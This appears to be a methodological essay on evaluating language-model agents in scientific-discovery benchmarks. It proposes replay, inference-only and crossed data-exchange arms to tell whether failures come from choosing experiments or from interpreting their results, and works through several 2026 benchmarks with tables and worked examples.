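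Six language models did the same task, all as choosers. GPT-5 found both the rule and the objects in 22 of 24 trials with an AND rule, GPT-5 mini in 15, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning chat model in 1. Among the human choosers, 34 of 51 succeeded. The paper states that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but no model received passive data, so the experiment can't show whether they gained. The paper also reports that the models lagged behind the top human explorers on AND rules, but it defines those explorers as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them.

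The missing passive arm would be easy to run because the sessions already contain every test and result. A fresh session of each model could read the record of an earlier one and answer the same questions. GPT-5 already scores close to the maximum, so the comparison could only show a loss from being passive. DeepSeek's reasoning model succeeded in 8 of the 24 trials, so its score could rise or fall. The trials cover only six different worlds, each repeated four times, so a serious comparison would need more objects or more rules.

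### The missing arms

Unlike the brain of a student or a dog, a language model's weights don't change during a session, so everything it learns during that session is in its transcript. If an evaluator copied the whole transcript into a fresh session, including any hidden reasoning that the software retains, the copy would have the same average score as the original. Any benefit of having chosen the experiments must therefore come from something in the transcript that the replay removes or rearranges, and evaluators can identify it by removing one thing at a time.

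| What the fresh session receives | What to compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Results and the chooser's notes, described as someone else's work | The original session | The effect of seeing the work as its own |
| Results alone, all at once | Results with the chooser's notes | The value of the notes |
| Results one at a time, with turns to write its own notes | The original session | The benefit of choosing when both sessions can analyze |
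| Another model's results alone | Its own model's results alone | How much more useful its own model's data are |

The arm with turns for new notes is closest to the human experiments. Results from the arm with the chooser's notes need careful interpretation, because the notes may already state the answer. A session that copies the last hypothesis from the notes will match the chooser's score without learning anything from the data. The evaluator can check for this by removing the final conclusion from the notes.

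*AgentIdeaBench* (2026) tests models on proposing scientific hypotheses from published papers. In one condition, a model searches for papers over several turns. In another, it receives a fixed, curated set and answers in a single pass. In the replay condition, it receives the exact papers that its own earlier search found, in a fresh context, and again answers in a single pass.

Across 28 models, searching raised scores by 0.33 over the curated set, while replaying the papers raised them by only 0.08, which was not statistically significant. The remaining 0.25, about three quarters of the gain, therefore depended on something other than which papers the model had. As with Geng and colleagues, this includes the effect of extra turns as well as control over the search. The benchmark has no hidden truth, so a higher score means a better-rated hypothesis, not necessarily a correct one.

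The last row of the table has a complication of its own. A model may do better with its own data because they suit it, or because the other model's data are simply worse. Giving both models both sets of data, always passively, separates these explanations. For example:

| | Model A reads | Model B reads |
|---|---|---|
| Data that A chose | 60% | 45% |
| Data that B chose | 50% | 47% |

The models average 52.5% with A's data and 48.5% with B's, so A chose data that were 4 points better. They average 53.5% with their own data and 47.5% with each other's, a 6-point advantage for data that a model chose itself. Geng and colleagues filled two of the four cells by having GPT-4o and Llama each read GPT-4o's data. The other two cells, in which each model would read Llama's data, are needed to tell whether the data suited the model that chose them.

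## Giving the agent expert-chosen evidence

When a model answers incorrectly from another model's data, the error may come from the data. In an inference-only arm, the agent receives evidence that is sufficient to identify the answer. The agent chooses no experiments, so the evaluator can attribute any failure to inference.

In the threshold world, Agent B cut at random and Agent A misread its results. Giving both agents the results of four halving cuts would raise B to 100% but leave A at 29%. B's earlier failures therefore came from how it chose its cuts, and A's from how it interpreted the results.

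Giving the agent expert-chosen evidence only works if the evidence is sufficient to identify the answer. When results are noisy, even a perfect reader sometimes fails, so the evaluator should run a strong inference procedure on the same data and compare the agent's score with that procedure's score instead of with 100%. The choice of experiments also must not reveal the answer. If the evidence contained experiments only on the true causes, an agent could name those variables without looking at the results.

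A useful addition is a comparison arm that gives the agent the same number of experiments, but poorly controlled ones. If the agent scores as well in this arm as it does with expert-chosen evidence, its success may come from the amount of data or from lucky guessing.

### Direct causes and total effects

Liu and colleagues ran both arms in Causal Discovery Bench, where the agent must identify an outcome's direct causes among candidate variables and estimate the size of each effect. The observations it buys show the variables as they naturally occur, while an experiment sets chosen variables to different values in two random groups.

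A small example shows why this is hard. Suppose raising A by 1 raises B by 2 and C by 1, and raising B by 1 raises the outcome Y by 3. These are the only direct effects, so B is the only direct cause of Y.

| Candidate | Correlated with Y? | Change in Y when the candidate rises by 1 and the others respond | Change in Y when the candidate rises by 1 and the others stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 6 | 0 |
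| B | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| C | Yes | 0 | 0 |

All three variables look like direct causes if the agent sees only correlations. An uncontrolled experiment rules out C, but A still looks like a direct cause because the experiment measures A's total effect, which passes through B. Only the controlled experiment measures direct effects.

An uncontrolled experiment can also hide a real cause. If A also had a direct effect of −6 on Y, it would cancel the +6 that passes through B, and raising A would appear to do nothing. Exact cancellation has zero probability in the benchmark because effects are drawn from continuous ranges, but near-cancellation could still leave a net effect too small to detect in a modest sample.

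The earlier result of 14 correct answers in 15 worlds came from an inference-only test that gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one set of observations and one controlled experiment per candidate. With the same amount of data from uncontrolled experiments, the model named exactly the right causes in 9 of the same 15 worlds.

### How much the fifteen pairs show

Fourteen out of 15 is a high score, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 68% to almost 100%. The comparison between the arms is even weaker. At best, five worlds favored the controlled evidence and none favored the uncontrolled evidence, which gives p = 0.06 on an exact sign test.

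The controlled package also makes inference about as easy as it can be. Every candidate has its own experiment, so the agent only has to check, one candidate at a time, whether the outcome differs between two groups. An agent's own record is rarely this tidy, and inference can be much worse on harder evidence, as it was when Gogleva and colleagues' models had to diagnose simulated organisms from a full experimental record.

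Another weakness is that Sonnet could still buy data in both arms. Extra purchases may have helped it reach 14. In the uncontrolled arm, it could have bought the missing controlled experiments, so its failures there may partly be due to choosing experiments poorly.

They may also partly reflect poor inference, because uncontrolled data can be enough for a skilled reader. In the small world above, a regression of Y on A, B and C together would give effects of 0, 3 and 0 from observations alone, given enough of them. Liu and colleagues note in an appendix that their worlds have no hidden variables, so adjusting for the right observed ones recovers each direct effect. An agent that took the total effects at face value would have missed this information in the observations. The drop from 14 to 9 therefore can't be attributed to the experiments alone.

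The same objection applies to a companion test, in which Sonnet received the true causal graph and only had to estimate the effects. Sonnet ran no controlled experiments in 15 sessions, which Liu and colleagues describe as a fundamental limitation. But an agent that knows the graph can estimate the effects by regressing the outcome on its direct causes, using observations that cost less than experiments. Skipping the controlled experiments could therefore have been a sensible way to save, which can only be judged by the accuracy of the estimates.

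The estimated effect sizes provide better evidence that self-directed work hurts performance. For causes that Sonnet identified correctly, its average error in effect size was 0.11 with supplied evidence and 0.32 when it had to run the investigation itself.

### Pricing the task

An evaluator who blames an agent's choices needs to know that better choices were affordable. Liu and colleagues therefore price each world by what a competent investigator would spend:

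B_test = 10(p + 1) × c_o + min(2k, p) × n × c_e

Here p is the number of candidates, k the number of direct causes, and n the number of samples in an adequate experiment. An observed sample costs c_o and an experimental one costs c_e. The first term covers an initial screen. The second covers a controlled experiment on each candidate that passes the screen, allowing for as many false positives as true causes. The sample size is n = 16σ²/δ², where σ² is the noise variance and δ is the smallest effect the world can contain. In a typical world, n is between 6 and 7.

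For example, in a world with eight candidates and two direct causes, each observed sample uses 1 unit of budget, each experimental sample uses 5, and an adequate experiment needs seven samples. The screen uses 90 units and four experiments use 140, so B_test is 230. Agents receive five times B_test by default, which is 1,150 here.

To check this allowance, Liu and colleagues wrote a reference procedure that screens the variables, runs one controlled experiment per candidate and applies a standard statistical test. It found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials at the default budget and in 60 of 300 at a fifth of it. (The trials cover 15 worlds, with 20 repetitions each.)

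The lower figure understates what a fifth of the default can achieve, because the procedure tests every candidate, including those that a good screen would eliminate. Testing them all in the example would take 370, well over the 230 available. Even an agent that tested only the right candidates could fail. If each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, two independent experiments will detect both causes only 64% of the time.

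A simple fixed plan almost always works at the default budget. At the same budget, Sonnet never found the exact set of causes in a series of random graphs with 6 to 18 variables. The average number of candidates it left unresolved rose from 4.6 to 8.5 as the graphs grew.

### Charging errors to the earliest failed step

Liu and colleagues trace each wrong answer about a candidate to the earliest step that failed. They check, in order, whether the agent tested the candidate, held the other variables fixed, used enough samples, and resolved and read the evidence correctly. Only 5.5% of attributed errors occurred at the last step, and the other 94.5% count as design errors.

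This share depends heavily on how many candidates the agent tests properly. Suppose an agent ignores every result and flips a coin for each candidate. It will be wrong about half of the candidates, whether or not it has tested them. If it runs proper experiments on 5.5% of candidates, 94.5% of its errors will fall on the others, and the method will attribute those errors to experiment design. But they come from the agent's inference, and better experiments would not reduce them.

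In general, let q be the share of candidates for which the agent has adequate evidence. Let e₁ be its error rate on those candidates and e₀ its error rate on the rest. The share of errors charged to design is

(1 − q)e₀ / [(1 − q)e₀ + qe₁]

A second agent has adequate evidence on 40% of candidates, with error rates of 2.6% on those and 30% on the rest. It reads evidence very well, and it also comes out at 94.5%. The error rate on candidates with adequate evidence, e₁, is the number to report because it separates the two agents.

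The random-graph results bear on e₁ because, among the candidates that Sonnet resolved, it named only 48% of the true causes in the smallest graphs and 44% in the largest. Liu and colleagues emphasize that this share hardly changes with graph size, so larger graphs mainly reduce how much the agent investigates. But missing more than half of these causes doesn't look like near-perfect inference, unless the evidence on many of the resolved candidates was poor.

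The method also infers the agent's steps only from its experiments. If the agent uses regression on observations to decide about a candidate, the method counts that candidate as never tested, and counts any misreading of the regression as a design error. The breakdown of errors also depends on the mix of worlds. Experiments without proper controls caused 44% of attributed errors in graphs where some causes act through others, and 1% in graphs where none do.

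*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of experiment planning that uses reaction systems, offers some independent support for the conclusion that the weakness lies in experiment design. The weaker models it tested could update their beliefs and tell hypotheses apart, but struggled to use this understanding to design experiments that would separate the hypotheses. This finding is based on another language model's judgments of the models' written reasoning, so it complements an inference-only arm but can't replace one.

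### What tools, money and instructions changed

The tool experiments are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 94.5%. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent four basic statistical tools, it found the exact causes more often than an agent without tools that had 125 times the budget. The agent with tools still averaged less than half a controlled experiment per session. The tools let it work from observations, which use little of the budget and can be enough in these worlds.

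Better analysis therefore fixed many failures that more controlled experiments could also have fixed. The gain can't be credited to inference alone, because the agent with tools also collected different data. A cleaner test would run a regression program on the same data the agent without tools had collected. If the program found the right causes, the agent's inference was at fault. Ji and colleagues applied a similar check to Unsatz and found more failures of inference than of data, the opposite of the result here.

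The 125-fold budget increase also changed the kind of error the agent made. Candidates that the agent never tested fell from 90% of attributed errors to none, while candidates it tested without controls rose from 6% to 81%. (Only 16 attributed errors remained at the largest budget, so the last figure is rough.)

The cap on each purchase worked differently. Without it, accuracy depended strongly on which of three prompts the agent received, but with a tight cap the prompts made no detectable difference. Accuracy peaked at a cap of 7 samples, close to the 6.58 that an adequate experiment in those worlds needed, so the cap seems to have supplied a sample size that the agent did not work out for itself. Such a cap is a useful diagnostic because it takes one design decision away from the agent and leaves the others.

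The written five-step procedure specified which comparison to run. The three models that followed it reached 87%, 73% and 40% exact answers. Three other models ran controlled experiments without instructions and reached 100%, 60% and 53%. Running the right kind of experiment evidently does not guarantee a correct answer. The weaker models must have tested too few candidates, used too few samples or misread their results. An inference-only arm for each model would measure how much of the loss came from misreading.

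### When interventions lower the score

An agent can also do worse with more evidence. In the Active Causal Discovery Benchmark, Deb and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.1% on causal arrows with observations alone and 31.7% on the same worlds when it could also choose interventions. Both scores were above the benchmark's random-graph floor of 23.6%.

The active runs started with the same observations, so a model that interpreted evidence perfectly could ignore any unhelpful results and would do no worse on average. If the drop is real, Sonnet must have misused the new results. Deb and colleagues suggest that it replaced correct arrows after intervening.

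However, the drop may be due to chance. The score was lower with interventions at five of the six difficulty levels, but each level has only eight worlds. Deb and colleagues tested the difference at two of the levels and found p = 0.50 and p = 0.20. GPT-5.4 scored about the same without interventions (22.6%) and with them (22.9%).

The benchmark also scores how well agents find connections regardless of direction. Dividing the arrow score by the connection score gives a rough idea of how often an agent points a correct connection the right way:

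| Method | Connections | Arrows | Arrows ÷ connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 46.6% | 23.6% | 51% |
| Sonnet 4.6, observations only | 57.7% | 36.1% | 63% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with interventions | 56.3% | 31.7% | 56% |

Random graphs have about half of the edge directions correct, as expected. Sonnet did only slightly better, even with interventions, which this benchmark uses mainly to determine those directions.

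Willingness to guess directions also affects these scores. The arrow score of PC, the statistical algorithm, rose from 13.6% to 42.7% once it could intervene. PC leaves an arrow undirected when observations can't determine its direction, and an undirected arrow earns no credit. Its connection score without interventions was 62.1%, so choosing every direction at random would have given an arrow score of about 31%. Most of the rise could therefore have come simply from assigning directions to more connections.

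Sonnet shows the same effect when it has statistical tools. Its arrow score rose from 15.0% without interventions to 28.0% with them, whereas without tools, interventions lowered the score. When it had tools but only observational data, it left most arrow directions undecided. An evaluator could conclude that interventions help or that they hurt, depending on whether the agent tested had tools.

The efficiency score adds another distortion because it gives full marks to agents that rarely intervene. If a world needs m interventions and the agent uses u, the score is m / max(u, m), so running four interventions when two would be enough halves the score. PC had the lowest efficiency of the active methods, at 89.6%, but produced the best graphs. An evaluator could avoid rewarding abstention by reporting efficiency only for runs that recovered the graph.

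Deb and colleagues could add an inference-only arm with little work, since they already compute a minimum sufficient set of interventions for each world. They could simulate those interventions and give Sonnet the results. But the set is sufficient only with unlimited samples, and the benchmark provides just 10 to 25 per intervention, so they would also have to run a strong statistical method on the same results for comparison.

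### Expert routes and supplied data elsewhere

*TwinLab-Bench*, which tests agents in simulated twins of real laboratories, has an expert route for each of its 52 tasks. Replaying these routes scored 97.8 out of 100 on average, while the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 45.0. The replay appears to submit the expert's own report along with the expert's experiments, so no agent interprets anything, and the 53-point gap can't be attributed to poor experiments alone. The replay does confirm that the twins and the scoring can support a correct answer. An inference-only arm would instead give an agent the expert's readings and ask it to write the report.

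The benchmark's other evidence on where agents fail comes from reading their records. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in 16 runs on tasks that need experiments. *TwinLab-Bench* attributes 12 of these failures to an experimental decision and 4 to reading or reporting the results. In one task, an assay for sugar in oysters read about 30% too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but never tested the tiny-volume transfer that delivered only about 70% of the sample.

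In the largest group, which has seven runs like this one, Opus accepted an explanation without testing it against an alternative. It is reasonable to count these as design errors, but Opus also made an inference error in each, because a careful reader would have noticed that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. Eight failed runs had used at least 90% of their budget, and only two of them passed when Opus tried again with twice as much.

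*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an inference-only arm. The agent studies the properties of one crystal and must predict the resonance frequency of another that obeys the same hidden equations. It also submits a causal graph. In the usual condition, GPT-5-mini started with two observations and chose its own interventions. In the supplied condition, it received a series of interventions selected to leave few graphs possible. Each row of the table covers 50 worlds, and a graph score of 1 is perfect.

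| Variables | Interventions | Correct predictions | Graph score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Self-chosen | 48% | 0.79 |
| 4 | Supplied | 90% | 0.73 |
| 6 | Self-chosen | 24% | 0.63 |
| 6 | Supplied | 44% | 0.57 |

GPT-5-mini's prediction score was much worse with data it chose itself than with expert-chosen data, but its graph score was slightly better with its own data. The two scores can differ because predicting the frequency requires only the equation for the frequency, while the graph score also covers every arrow between the properties. A conclusion about whether selection or inference is the bottleneck therefore applies only to the type of answer that the evaluator scores.

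Yang and colleagues conclude that supplied interventions can't replace the agent's own experimenting. The small drops in graph score support this only modestly, and the amounts of data may also have differed, since agents typically left about half of their intervention budget unused. The evaluator also can't attribute every remaining error to inference, because data that leaves "few possible graphs" may still leave more than one.

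In *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025), agents work out properties of simulated pairs of stars, such as their masses or greatest speed. An agent either observes the stars at up to 100 moments of its choosing or receives the complete table of positions. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 49.4% of tasks with its own observations and 73.9% with the table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21.5% and 39.5%, respectively. Both models are old, so the scores matter less now than the design of the comparison.

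The table isolates inference because expert solutions can get the right answers from it, so poor selection can't explain the 26% of tasks that o4-mini-high still failed. The gap between the two conditions is harder to interpret. The table contains far more data than the 100 observations the agent could choose, and o4-mini-high chose only 33 on average. The pass marks also differ. Answers from the table had to be within 5% of the truth, while answers from the agent's own observations could be up to 70% off on the hardest tasks, which makes the measured gap too small.

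In one of the tasks, the stars follow a very elongated orbit and spend only 0.2% of their time near their closest approach. Koblischke and colleagues found that an expert solution's estimate of the closest distance was off by 70% with 100 evenly spaced observations, but by only 2% with 50 well-planned ones. A matched arm could give an agent those 50 observations and compare its answer with the one it reaches from 50 observations it chose itself. The amount of data would be the same, and only the choice of observation times would differ.

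## Exchanging data and hypotheses between agents

An expert's data can show whether an agent interprets good evidence correctly, but experts are scarce and their experiments may not suit every agent. A crossed design uses data from other agents instead. Every agent investigates the same worlds on the same budget. New sessions of each agent then answer from every agent's data, including its own. The results form a table with a row for each agent that collected data and a column for each agent that interpreted it.

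### Reading a crossed table

Suppose three agents, P, Q and R, produce these scores:

| | P interprets | Q interprets | R interprets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data P chose | 52% | 56% | 60% | 56% |
| Data Q chose | 40% | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Data R chose | 34% | 44% | 54% | 44% |
| Average | 42% | 52% | 56% | 50% |

As in the earlier two-model table, the row averages compare the data. The agents score 12 points higher on average with P's experiments than with R's. The column averages compare inference, where R is best and P is worst, 14 points below R. With their own data, the three agents score 52%, 56% and 54%, so their ordinary scores would not show either difference.

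The interaction is whatever the averages don't explain:

Interaction = cell − row average − column average + overall average

This is 52 − 56 − 42 + 50 = 4 points for P reading its own data. The other two agents also gain 4 points on their own data, and every agent loses 2 points on each of the other datasets. Data are therefore worth 6 points more to the agent that chose them.

A row for random data would show how much each agent's choices raise or lower each reader's score. If Q scored 45% with random data, P's choices would raise Q's score by 11 points and R's would lower it by 1 point.

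An interaction can also appear when no dataset is specially suited to a particular agent. In the threshold world, Agent A, which misreads good data, and Agent B, which reads random data perfectly, both score 29% on their own data. On each other's data they score 8% and 100%, an average of 54%, which is 25 points higher. The gap arises because A's misreading cuts every score to 29% of what a perfect reader would get, which removes more points when the data are good. The interaction disappears if the evaluator compares the logarithms of the scores instead.

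Machine-learning researchers have used crossed designs for years because labelled datasets often outlast the models that selected them. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, had three kinds of text classifier pick the documents they were least sure how to label. They trained all three on each selection and on equal numbers of random documents. With a fifth of the documents labelled, classifiers did better with their own selection than with random documents in 10 of 12 cases, but better with another classifier's selection than with random documents in only 10 of 24. Many of the differences were below one percentage point, so these counts are only a rough guide.

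Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, ran a similar test with three small pretrained language models. Training on data selected by another model was significantly better than training on random data in 40 of 72 cases and significantly worse in 17. Transfer worked better when the two models would have picked similar examples, although the correlation was weak. When Jelenić and colleagues left out the rounds before the datasets reached 500 examples, only 5 transfers were worse than random. Data that help only the model that selected them may therefore be a problem mainly when datasets are small. As with the Atari programs, though, these models are only loosely comparable to language-model agents.

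### What a fixed record leaves out

An agent that receives another agent's record cannot choose which experiments to run. After seeing three of P's experiments, Q might think of a rule that P never considered and want to test it, but the fourth experiment in the record is the one P chose. Q's score with P's data therefore doesn't show how well Q would have done if it had chosen the experiments from that point on.

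Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a new agent departs from a recorded session of software repair. When a larger model took over from a smaller one early in a session, its first action differed from the recorded one 74% of the time. A new copy of the smaller model also differed 35% of the time, because the software that ran the model did not reproduce its outputs exactly. When the recorded session came from the larger model, the smaller model's first action differed 77% of the time, and that of a new copy of the larger model differed 6% of the time. Both models were small and solved almost none of the tasks, so the study is better evidence about agents' actions than about their results.

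An evaluator with a simulator can test steering directly. The evaluator restores the simulated world to its state after P's first few experiments, gives Q the results of those experiments and lets Q choose the rest. As a control, a new copy of P continues from the same point with the same results. The difference in performance between Q and the copy reflects both their later choices and their inference, so this test supplements the crossed table but can't replace it.

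### Eighty generated worlds

In Unsatz, published in November 2026, Ji and colleagues exchanged data and hypotheses between experimenting agents. The benchmark has 80 worlds, four in each of 20 domains such as ecology, chemical kinetics and spectroscopy. A generator writes each world's equations from a secret seed, and 35 of the worlds contain hidden states that ordinary measurements do not record.

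The agent gets a short description, runs experiments within a budget, and proposes equations in a small programming language. One ecology world has a budget of 243 units. A standard run uses 2 units, holding a population at a fixed level uses 8, and reading one hidden state at one moment uses 15. In that world, GPT-6 Astra ran 18 experiments and took 7 of these readings.

Agents propose only the structure of the equations, meaning which variables exist and how they affect each other. One shared program, the fitter, estimates the coefficients for every agent. This makes exchanges easy, because the fitter can fit any agent's structure to any other agent's data.

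Ji and colleagues score the final equations on tests the agent never sees, including unfamiliar starting conditions, new interventions and much longer runs. In the 64 worlds without built-in randomness, the equations pass if their error on the hardest group of tests is below a tenth of the system's own variation. Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24 each. Across all nine models, 490 of the 720 episodes failed.

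### Whether the data were sufficient

Ji and colleagues fitted the true structure to the data from each failed episode. The fitter searched from six random starting points and could get stuck, so they also ran it from the true coefficients. They ran both fits on the successful episodes too.

| Result of fitting the true structure | Failed episodes | Solved episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Passes from random starts | 268 (55%) | 140 (61%) |
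| Passes only from the true coefficients | 180 (37%) | 84 (37%) |
| Not determined by the data | 42 (9%) | 6 (3%) |

By this measure, the failed agents' data were almost as good as the successful agents'. The share of failures in which the data did not determine the coefficients varied by model, from zero for Astra to 14% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which used only 53% of its budget on average.

The 180 cases in the middle row are hard to classify. The data identify the coefficients, but the fitter doesn't find them without help. An agent could have proposed the right structure, seen a poor fit and discarded it. To check whether the fitter caused the failures, Ji and colleagues refitted 248 failed final programs with a much larger search, and none of them passed. But that check covers only the structures that agents kept, so it would miss a correct one that an agent had discarded.

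Random experiments did no worse than the calibration design. When the fitter used random starts, the true structure passed in 27 of 40 deterministic worlds with random data and in 24 with calibration data. When one of the fitter's six starts used the true coefficients, random data were sufficient in all 64 deterministic worlds. A skilled experimenter could not have improved on that result, so the test could not have distinguished a skilled experimenter from a random one when the reader had that much help.

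The generous budgets help explain this. Ji and colleagues set each budget by finding the cheapest design, in a series ranging from 8 to 60 experiments, that let the true structure pass, then multiplying its cost by a factor between 2.5 and 4. Astra solved 23 of the 40 worlds with the smaller factors and 25 of the 40 with the larger ones, so the choice of factor within this range made little difference.

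### Exchanging structures

In the next test, Ji and colleagues used the agents' final structures instead of the true equations. For worlds that Astra had solved and another agent had failed, they fitted each agent's structure to the other's data. Astra's structure passed on the failing agent's data in 193 of 210 cases. Thirteen of the failed episodes had no final program to fit, so the failing agent's structure could be tested on Astra's data in only 197 cases, and it passed in 11. Fable's structures also transferred well, passing on 123 of 132 datasets from agents that had failed in worlds Fable solved.

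Restricting the comparison with Astra to the 197 episodes that have both structures gives a small crossed table, with the number of passes in each cell:

| | Astra's structure | Failing agent's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's data | 197 | 11 |
| Failing agent's data | 180 | 0 |

On average, replacing the failing agent's structure with Astra's raises the pass rate by 93 points, while replacing its data with Astra's raises it by 7.

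The selection of worlds exaggerates the first number. The table includes only worlds where Astra succeeded and the other agent failed, so Astra's structures had already passed the hidden tests before the exchange and the other agent's had already failed them. This guarantees the 197 and the 0. A full crossed design would also include worlds that both agents solved, that neither solved, and that only the weaker agent solved. No agent solved 26 of the 80 worlds, so those had no successful structure to exchange.

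Still, the 180 passes show that a structure one agent found without access to the truth usually worked with data from an agent that had failed.

### Why exchanging structures is not exchanging inference

An agent infers a structure from its data, and the structure may be wrong because the data were misleading. Refitting that structure to better data can change its coefficients but not its form. The failing agents never saw Astra's data, and they might have proposed different structures if they had.

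The threshold world shows how much this can distort the result. Agent B's random cuts leave 8 to 12 as possible thresholds, and it guesses 9 when the threshold is at 11. Agent A's halving cuts rule out 9, so B's answer fails on A's data. The correct answer, 11, is consistent with B's data. Exchanging answers would therefore suggest that B had adequate data and a bad hypothesis, when B's only fault was its poor choice of cuts.

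The sufficiency test is lenient for a similar reason. An investigator who doesn't know the structure needs data that also count against rival structures.

Unsatz contains some evidence that agents lacked such data. In deterministic worlds, 321 final programs ran properly but failed, and 163 of these fitted the agent's own experiments with a typical error below a tenth of the signal's variation. In one ecology world, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash's training error fell by 76% between its first and final models, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. In the final model, a population at the lowest feed rate grew without limit once it passed 0.97, a level it never reached in the agent's runs at that feed rate.

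But a close fit doesn't prove that the data were uninformative. In five of the domains, sensor noise was between about a thirtieth and a thousandth of the signal, so the true structure may often have fitted much better than the agent's. The evaluator could compare how well the two structures fit the agent's own data. If the true structure fits clearly better, the agent had evidence against its model and missed a better one. If both fit equally well, the agent needed another experiment to tell them apart.

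In other tests in Unsatz, an investigator reasons from scratch. Ji and colleagues ran conventional equation-finding programs on different datasets from the 64 deterministic worlds. Together, the programs solved 6 worlds with Astra's data, 6 with random data and 3 with data from the calibration design. These results give little sign that Astra's data were better, but the programs solved so few worlds that a real difference could be hard to see.

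Four of the language-model agents also repeated 18 worlds with every hidden state recorded. They solved 17 of 72 episodes, up from 8 when the states were hidden. The 55 failures are stronger evidence of poor inference than the results of exchanging structures, because the agents had much better measurements and a fresh chance to interpret them. However, the agents still chose their own experiments.

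Giving agents a hypothesis with part of the correct structure also helped, even when they had to choose their experiments themselves. Ji and colleagues built pairs of worlds that shared one mechanism, such as a particular way for a response to level off. Agents that started the second world with a correct program for the first solved it in 15 of 42 episodes, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In control worlds that lacked the shared mechanism, agents with the program solved 2 of 42 episodes and agents without it solved 1 of 64.

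Filling the missing cell of the crossed design would require running each failing agent in a new session with Astra's experiments, the fitter and no money for further experiments. If most of these sessions succeeded, the original failures would have come largely from the agents' own data after all. Geng and colleagues ran a passive transfer of this kind when they gave Llama the queries GPT-4o had chosen.

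### Two verdicts from November 2026

Ji and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in finding the structure, whereas Liu and colleagues, in Causal Discovery Bench, charge 94.5% of attributed errors to experimental design. Generous budgets can't explain the disagreement, because the default budget in Causal Discovery Bench is five times its own reference cost. The benchmarks do differ in other ways:

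| | Unsatz | Causal Discovery Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Structures that carry at least 48 bits | Sets of causes, 18 bits at most |
| Fitting | Nonlinear equations with up to 16 coefficients | Linear effects |
| Ordinary data | Usually enough if the structure is known | Misleading without the right adjustment |
| Rule for assigning blame | Does the true structure work with the agent's data? | What is the earliest step the agent failed? |

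The number of possible answers affects how much work remains after a good experiment. In Causal Discovery Bench, each candidate either is or isn't a direct cause, so even 18 candidates allow only about 262,000 answers, and a controlled experiment on each candidate settles whether it is a cause. In Unsatz, the generator keeps a world only if its structural choices carry at least 48 bits, meaning the chance of generating the same choices again is at most one in 280 trillion. The agent has to invent a structure that works, but it doesn't have to match the original. Only 6 of the 230 successful programs had the same terms as the truth.

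No experiment available in Unsatz does this for the agent. In the original runs of the 18 hidden-state worlds that Ji and colleagues later repeated, agents took direct readings of a hidden state in 122 of 162 episodes. In 69 episodes, the final program had the right number of hidden states, but only 8 of those programs passed, so the agents had often found out what hidden states there were without working out how they behaved.

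Fitting is also easier in Causal Discovery Bench. With the other variables held fixed, a candidate's direct effect is the difference between two averages, so there is no search in which a correct answer can get stuck. Causal Discovery Bench has no equivalent of the 180 awkward cases in Unsatz.

The role of ordinary data is less clear. In Causal Discovery Bench, regression on observations can replace controlled experiments, but the agent has to know which variables to include. In the random graphs, Liu and colleagues can choose any variable that has causes as the outcome, so some candidate variables may be effects of the outcome, and including them would distort the estimates. With a controlled experiment, the agent doesn't have to work out which variables to include. One good design decision can therefore make inference much easier, which makes design seem more important.

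The rules for assigning blame would give different results for the same episode. Suppose an agent never ran the experiment that would have refuted its model, but the true structure works with the data it collected. Liu and colleagues' rule would attribute the failure to the missing experiment, while Ji and colleagues' test would attribute it to the structure of the agent's model. Agent B in the threshold world is an example, and many of the 163 Unsatz programs that fitted their own data could be too. As a remedy, Ji and colleagues recommend testing a model where it could fail, which is partly advice about choosing experiments.

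Conversely, applying the Unsatz test to Causal Discovery Bench could make many errors now attributed to experiment design look like inference errors, because a modest number of observations may be enough once the evaluator supplies the true causes.

The repair tasks in ACED-Bench show why the earliest failed step may not be the underlying fault. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 15 experiments to fix a simulated production system with about 25 controls. Agents ran a combination that worked in only 20% of episodes, but once they had, they recommended it 95% of the time. If each failure were attributed to its earliest failed step, nearly all of them would therefore be attributed to experimentation.

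An agent chooses each experiment partly by interpreting earlier ones. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in about 90% of episodes, but found a working combination in only about half. In most of the failures, their answers lacked a second control or the right dose, which they might have worked out from results they already had. Astra both fixed and correctly explained the fault in 41% of worlds when it saw only its latest result and its own notes, and in 56% when Chen and colleagues let it see its full history. The budget was the same, so better access to old evidence reduced failures that someone reading a simple trace would have attributed to the choice of experiments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their trace shows where failures occur but doesn't establish their causes, which would take further controlled experiments.

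## Testing whether the agent uses its results as it goes

An agent can beat random selection in two ways. It can pick a set of experiments that would be informative whatever the results, and it can revise its next experiment in light of the last result. The selection gain includes both. Separating them takes one more arm, in which the agent commits to a batch design, meaning that it picks all its experiments before seeing any results:

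- Gain from placement = S(batch, agent) − S(random, agent)
- Gain from adapting = S(self, agent) − S(batch, agent)

### Placing cuts and revising them

In the threshold world, an agent that has to fix four cuts in advance does best to space them evenly, for example at 3, 6, 9 and 12. These cuts divide the 16 positions into four blocks of three and one block of four. The results show which block holds the threshold, which provides

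4 × (3/16) × log₂(16/3) + (4/16) × log₂(4) = 2.31 bits

Identifying one of 16 positions takes 4 bits, and four adaptive cuts provide all of them.

| Four cuts | Right answer | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29% | 1.89 |
| Evenly spaced, fixed in advance | 31% | 2.31 |
| Halving, each chosen after the last result | 100% | 4 |

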